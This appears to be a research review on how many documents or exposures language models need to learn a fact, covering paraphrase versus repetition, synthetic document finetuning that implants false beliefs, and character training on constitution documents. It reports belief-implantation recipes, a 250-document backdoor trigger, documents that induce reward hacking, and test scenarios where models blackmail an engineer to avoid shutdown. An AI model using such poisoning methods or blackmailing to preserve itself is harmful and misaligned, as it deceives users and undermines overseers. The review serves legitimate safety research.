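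Adding meanings helps much more than adding wordings. With $\rho$ at 0.8, 100 texts spread evenly over ten meanings contain about 11 independent signals, compared with 1.25 if they all share one. When some meanings are more common than others, Kazdan and colleagues replace $K$ with

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_z w_z^2}$$

where $w_z$ is the share of the texts that express meaning $z$. Suppose half of a developer's documents say that the assistant doesn't flatter and the other half are divided equally among five other traits. The six traits then count as only 3.3 meanings.

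The number of distinct meanings in a large corpus is hard to count, so Kazdan and colleagues estimate it from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. They embedded about 190 million web pages and measured how similar each page in a sample was to its nearest neighbor. The gap between neighbors shrank at a steady rate as the sample grew to about a million pages, and much faster in samples of more than 10 million. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that sample size. Generated text may therefore run out of new meanings sooner than its volume suggests.

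However, embeddings are an imperfect guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared programming problems from a benchmark with similar training texts. The chance that two texts were duplicates in meaning rose almost steadily with the similarity of their embeddings, but no similarity threshold cleanly separated duplicates from other pairs.

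### The cost of repeats by model size

If later restatements are redundant, they might also do harm. Kazdan and colleagues tested this by training models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on pages drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages, so a smaller pool meant more repetition. Even a small pool hardly affected the smaller models' loss on unseen text. Larger models trained on a small pool did worse than models of the same size trained on almost entirely fresh text, and the gap widened with model size.

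But the larger models were also trained on each page more times. Each model's amount of training text was proportional to its size, so the largest model drew ten times as much text as the smallest from the same pool. If a page averages 1,000 tokens, the smallest model would have processed each page in the smallest pool about 7 times, and the largest model about 70 times. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from model size.

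Kazdan and colleagues found that the penalty grew faster with compute than expected from the number of repeats alone, and they take this as evidence that $\rho$ rises with scale. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because the repeated pages were identical, and identical texts produce identical gradients in a model of any size. They used exact copies because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize when different texts have the same meaning, and they describe the copies as a worst case.

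Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, used models of the same sizes but controlled the amount of repetition better, by keeping repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens. They varied only how concentrated the repetition was, from a large set of documents repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times.

The loss on unseen text was highest in between, at 1.0% to 4.2% above its level without repeats. The most harmful number of repeats, $R$, fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to about 155 in the largest, roughly following

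$$R \propto N^{-0.96}$$

The most damaging number of repeats hardly changed when the researchers trained a model on a quarter or four times the usual amount of text, so model size seems to be responsible for the trend. This is likely because larger models can memorize a larger set of documents from fewer repeats. The damage is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats because a model memorizes little from very few repeats, and a tiny set repeated many times takes up little of its capacity. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since the fitted formula gives less than one repeat for a model with 70 billion parameters.

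It is less clear that repetition hurts larger models more. Chudnovsky and colleagues measure the damage as wasted compute, based on how much compute a model trained without repeats would need to reach the same loss. In the worst case, repetition wasted 19% of the smallest model's compute and 33% of the largest model's. However, their fitted loss curve implies that repetition raised the loss by about 0.17 in the smallest model and only about 0.08 in the largest. Loss falls more slowly with compute as models grow, so a smaller increase in loss corresponds to a larger share of wasted compute.

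Both experiments measured how repeats affect everything else a model learns, and neither tested how well it learned the repeated text. A few pages about an assistant's character would also make up far less than 10% of pretraining data, although they could easily exceed that share in finetuning.

### Does a paraphrase reinforce a fact or waste an exposure?

The effective sample size measures how varied the updates are, not how far they move a model towards a fact. Exact copies of one text have $\rho = 1$, so any number of them counts as a single signal. But the models of Xu and colleagues needed 16 to 64 copies before they could recite a text, so the later copies did have an effect.

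The same overlap that reduces variety also increases the combined push. The part of the gradient that comes from the meaning has length $\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$ and points the same way for every restatement, so $n$ restatements add up to $n\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$. Raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.8 makes this push 2.8 times as strong, so about 35 restatements would move the model as far as 100 did at $\rho = 0.1$. This assumes that gradients are equally long in both models and don't shrink as the model learns, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

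The gradient test therefore has two possible readings. Each paraphrase may strengthen what the model learned from the others, so a larger model needs fewer exposures. Or rewording may add nothing beyond repetition, so only new contexts and explanations help. Both could be true at once, since a large model might need only a few exposures and learn just as much from identical copies as from paraphrases.

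Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each paraphrase than a 1-billion-parameter model did, which is consistent with reinforcement. But the larger model also gained more from each exact repetition. Alignment can't explain that advantage, because exact repetitions are perfectly aligned in both models, and whatever does explain it could also explain the advantage for paraphrases.

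A better test is whether paraphrases become as effective as repetitions as models grow. In Lee and colleagues' small-batch experiments, paraphrases became more effective than repetitions somewhere between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Alignment alone could make a paraphrase as effective as a copy, but not more effective, so the larger models must still have treated the two differently.

Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B learned more from paraphrases than from copies, and Berglund and colleagues found the same for GPT-3. These results also rule out the strict form of redundancy. GPT-3 is an old model, though, and a newer one with far fewer parameters may be more sensitive to meaning.

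A weaker version, in which rewording helps at first and then stops helping, fits the evidence better. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Lee and colleagues, rotating through ten versions of each document postponed the decline from overfitting only from about 20 exposures to about 40. If every independent text can provide about 20 useful exposures, the ten versions were worth two texts. The formula then gives

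$$\frac{10}{1 + 9\rho} = 2, \qquad \rho \approx 0.44$$

With this value, even an unlimited supply of paraphrases would be worth only 2.25 texts and would postpone the decline to about 45 exposures.

That limit is too strict in general, because Tang and colleagues got high accuracy from a model of similar size by training it on a huge number of paraphrases. Their paraphrases may have been more varied than the ones Lee and colleagues used. $\rho$ must therefore depend on how the paraphrases are written as well as on the model.

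Lee and colleagues found that auxiliary views, which add new contexts and explanations, helped more than paraphrases did. The extra copies in their token-matched comparison could have held the other conditions back, so they trained the 7-billion-parameter model again without those copies. The best scores on inference questions were 46.5% with auxiliary views alone, 42.1% with repetitions and 41.5% with paraphrases, so the extra copies didn't explain the difference.

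The advantage of auxiliary views also grew between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. If larger models treated every text about the same facts as a duplicate, auxiliary views should have become redundant along with paraphrases. Kazdan and colleagues allow for this by describing meaning as a hierarchy, in which two texts can share a topic but make different points about it. A textbook chapter and a blog post about flattery would then count as partly separate meanings and raise $K$. The size of the increase depends on how similar their gradients are, which the experiment with translations and swapped characters did not measure.

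## How many documents are used to teach the largest models, and would fewer do?

Researchers usually train a model on 10,000 to 40,000 generated documents to teach it one false claim, but fewer can be enough. In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model typically began to accept such claims somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and repeated documents could replace many of the different ones. The studies that compare model sizes did not test for the smallest number that works, so whether even larger models need fewer is unknown.

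### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document finetuning trains a finished model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues used this method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, 2025). They started with a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true. One such account said that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake (the usual advice is 350°F) and put frozen butter in the batter.

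They listed the key facts in this account. For each fact, a language model proposed types of documents that might mention it, then came up with ideas for specific documents of each type. It wrote several documents for each idea and revised them. The target model then trained on the documents as it would in pretraining, usually in a single pass. Most of these documents are auxiliary views, such as news articles and textbook passages about baking temperatures.

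Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the same number in *Believe It or Not*, at about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens for one claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 documents per claim, in one pass.

These figures overstate the number of exposures to any one statement, because the account behind a claim contains several key facts and a document may cover only one of them. If there were ten key facts and each document covered one, 40,000 documents would provide about 4,000 exposures to each fact.

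Documents are also cheap to generate. According to Slocum and colleagues, 40,000 cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model, so a researcher who only wants the method to work has little reason to find out how many are necessary.

### What happens with fewer documents

Slocum and colleagues measured how the number of documents affects one large model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents and then tested its belief in the documents' claim, meaning whether it behaved as if the claim were true. The easier tests were open questions about the topic and multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. In the hardest test, they gave the model both the true and the false account and asked which was more likely to be correct.

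Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. After 10,000 documents, the model passed the easier tests for most of the more plausible claims, such as a false report about a golfer's career. More documents still helped with the hardest test and with blatantly false claims, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The usual 40,000 documents is therefore 4 to 20 times the number needed for a plausible claim on an easy test, but it isn't obviously too many for a claim that contradicts basic physics.

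Wang and colleagues varied the number of documents from 10,000 to 80,000 and found that more documents increased belief for every model they tried. Slocum and colleagues' model had already accepted the plausible claims by about 10,000 documents, so Wang and colleagues' range starts too high to show whether fewer would be enough.

Using fewer documents also helps with another problem, which is that a model trained on documents about a single claim tends to bring up the topic where it isn't relevant. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned a false story about the approval of a drug for a nerve disease, and it mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 8,000 made these mentions much rarer but also weakened the belief. The researchers got a better trade-off by keeping all 40,000, adding an equal number of ordinary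 web pages, and starting each generated document with a short marker that the model did not have to predict. The model could then associate talking about the topic with the marker.

Sutradhar and Roger found a different kind of damage. Models trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional or invented ones. They did not report whether fewer documents would have avoided this.

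Their main experiment used only 200 to 500 documents per claim, but this is not a minimum. They trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, stating each claim in the prompt before its documents. They then prompted the model with claims it had never trained on. It acted on these claims, without citing the prompt as its source, in 65% of responses after training on 100 other claims and in 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. The model was learning to believe whatever appeared in that part of the prompt, and it gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than a model trained on the claim itself.

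### Repeats, paraphrases or new documents

A developer who needs 40,000 exposures does not necessarily need 40,000 different documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so the model trained on each one more often. For the more plausible claims, they could use substantially fewer documents without weakening the model's belief. Blatantly false claims needed more distinct documents. Belief in one of these claims fell from 80% to 50% on open questions when the model trained on 2,000 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once each.

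Exact repetition therefore seems much less harmful when the repeated documents differ from one another. GPT-3, by contrast, learned almost nothing from copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. Llama 3.3 70B is a newer model and the tests were different, but a plausible explanation is that a few thousand different documents contain most of the variety a model can use, and further passes strengthen what it has learned. Wang and colleagues also found that additional passes over the documents increased Llama 3.3 70B's belief on every test.

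Variety matters more when the model has to apply a claim than when it is asked about the claim directly. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original account. On direct questions, these paraphrases worked about as well as a varied set, but varied documents were far better when the model had to apply the claim without being asked about it. One such test asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and another asked for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

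This may explain why Wang and colleagues found paraphrases nearly as good as documents. They compared 1 million tokens of each, and the two sets did about equally well on their hardest test, in which the model chooses between the true and false accounts. Even that test is a direct question about the claim. A developer who tested a model only with direct questions could conclude that paraphrases are enough and miss most of the benefit of auxiliary views.

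The content of each document matters too. Slocum and colleagues took poor documents, which contained vague statements and contradicted the original account, and had a language model revise them with different goals. Making the documents more consistent with the account helped substantially, as did stating the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none.

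Wang and colleagues found partly by accident that consistency matters. They first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief, then found a bug. The model that wrote the first drafts had not received the full account, so the drafts sometimes contradicted that account. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

The documents' realism matters little. Slocum and colleagues labelled every document at the top as synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false, yet training on these documents still implanted most claims. The label weakened belief only in the blatantly false ones. A developer who wants to use fewer documents should therefore work on their content before their realism.

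### Why a handful of exposures is not enough

A 70-billion-parameter model may be able to recite a text after a handful of exposures, and 250 planted documents can teach models of several sizes to respond to a trigger. Thousands of documents is far more than either, but they are used to teach something harder.

The model has to keep asserting the claim when someone argues against it. Merely being able to recite the documents would not make it do so. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the implanted belief, except for some of the blatantly false claims, while models that had only read the claim in their prompt often abandoned it.

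Most of the claims also contradict what the model learned in pretraining, which affects how hard they are to teach. For 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability predicted the success of training fairly well, with an $r^2$ of about 0.6 on most tests. Fewer documents might therefore be enough to teach information that doesn't contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

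The same model can pass some tests of belief and fail others. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a false inverse cube law. The model then used the false law to solve a physics problem, but recognized the true law when it could compare the two. It evidently needed fewer exposures to apply the false law than it would need to prefer it to the true one.

Training few parameters may also increase the number of documents a model needs. Slocum and colleagues left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, known as a LoRA adapter. With the smallest possible adapter, a single pass over 40,000 documents worked much worse than with their usual one. Ten passes, or 400,000 exposures, restored a strong belief. The number of exposures needed therefore depends on how many parameters are trained as well as on the size of the model. Wang and colleagues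 got better results on blatantly false claims when they trained all the parameters of Llama 3.3 70B instead of an adapter. A developer who trains a whole model may therefore need fewer documents than these studies suggest.

### Does a larger model need fewer?

Larger models believe implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones when both train on a large number of documents.

| Models compared | Claims | Belief as size or capability increases |
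|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Blatantly false | Roughly constant |
| A family with the same design and training data at every size | Blatantly false | Constant or rising |
| Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters | Six, from conceivable to blatantly false | Constant on open questions, rising on harder tests |
| GPT-4.1 series, trained on conversations instead of documents | False claims | Rising |

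The first two comparisons come from Wang and colleagues and the other two from Slocum and colleagues. The second comparison is the best controlled because its models differ only in size.

None of them measures an exposure threshold. If a small model needs 10,000 documents and a large one needs 2,000, both will score the same after 40,000. Most models already score close to the maximum on open questions, which is probably why those results are flat across model sizes. The larger open models did better on the harder tests, which leave more room for improvement. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalize better from small amounts of finetuning data. If that is right, they should also need fewer documents, but the comparison of sizes doesn't test this directly.

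Two other effects could distort the trend. Larger models usually contain more knowledge of physics and recent events, which makes false claims harder to teach them. A flat line could therefore mean that size has no effect, or that better learning and stronger prior knowledge cancel out. Slocum and colleagues also developed their method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which had the strongest beliefs of all the open models, and they acknowledge that tuning the method to this model could be the reason. The upward trend in the Llama family may therefore partly reflect tuning, although this can't explain the trend in the other families.

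A larger model may also apply a new belief more selectively. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* compared models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger one mostly left unrelated beliefs alone, but did not always update the related ones. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence about the effect of size.

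It is not known whether a much larger model would need only a few hundred documents. If the number of documents needed fell as steeply with model size as it does for recitation, with an exponent of −0.67, a model ten times the size of Llama 3.3 70B would need about 430 to 2,100, compared with 2,000 to 10,000 for the smaller model. But there is no good reason to expect the same exponent, and the experiments with descriptions of teachers suggest that size matters much less for acting on a description than for reciting it. Finding out would require repeating the comparison of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents on models of several sizes.

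### Documents about an assistant's character

Developers also use synthetic documents to teach a model about itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describes preliminary work in which Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in its training tasks to get a high score. The documents contained no demonstrations, but they could make the model exploit such flaws more or less often, depending on what they said about Claude.

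The fullest public account of character training with documents is also from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated more than 300 million tokens of text about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote several documents for each subtype, with the whole constitution in its prompt, and a fresh copy of Claude revised each one. The documents could criticize the constitution or barely mention it, as long as they did not misrepresent it.

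Three hundred million tokens is 15 times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for a single claim, but a constitution makes many claims. If it made a hundred separate claims and the text covered them equally, each would get 3 million tokens, or 6,000 documents of 500 tokens. That would be within the range in which Llama 3.3 70B began to believe an ordinary false claim. The figure of a hundred is an assumption, though, and the real number of exposures per claim could be much higher or lower.

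Kutasov and colleagues tested behavior with fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The constitution does not mention these scenarios. Training on the documents, followed by a small amount of general chat data, reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the amount of text approached 350 million tokens, so fewer documents would have produced a worse result in this case. (The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, but Kutasov and colleagues expect this to matter little.)

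They also checked whether the models had merely memorized the constitution. Models that scored higher on factual questions about it also gave answers more in line with it on open questions and blackmailed less often. But the models' answers about what Claude believes still differed from their answers about what they themselves believe, even in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model. A model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself, and it is unclear whether more documents of the same kind would fix this.

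Improving the text can sometimes reduce how much is needed. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it behaved well in scenarios similar to the tests. About 85 million tokens of these reduced the average rate of misbehavior from 22% to about 1%. Only 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, had the same effect. Claude had revised each answer in these conversations with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that final step, the rate fell only to 19%. The result can't be compared directly with the one for constitution documents, because the conversations demonstrate behavior and give reasons for it rather than describing it, and because the tests and starting points differed. Still, the advice conversations reduced the amount of text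 needed by a factor of 28, which is more than any measured effect of model size on the number of documents.

Public information on how many exposures a frontier model needs has large gaps. Kutasov and colleagues give the total amount of text and explain how they varied it, but they don't give the number of passes, the batch size, the learning rate, how often each part of the constitution appears, or the number of parameters in their models. They report using these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but don't give the amounts. Their experiments mainly used Anthropic's mid-sized and small models, and they write that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

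In late 2025, users reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce long passages of a document about its own character. We would expect this from a large model trained on a text more than a few times, but it reveals little about how many exposures the model had. The exact wording could have come from copies of the document or from quotations in other texts. In their instructions, Kutasov and colleagues ask for direct quotes from the constitution wherever natural, so a set of documents written for variety could still repeat the same sentences thousands of times.
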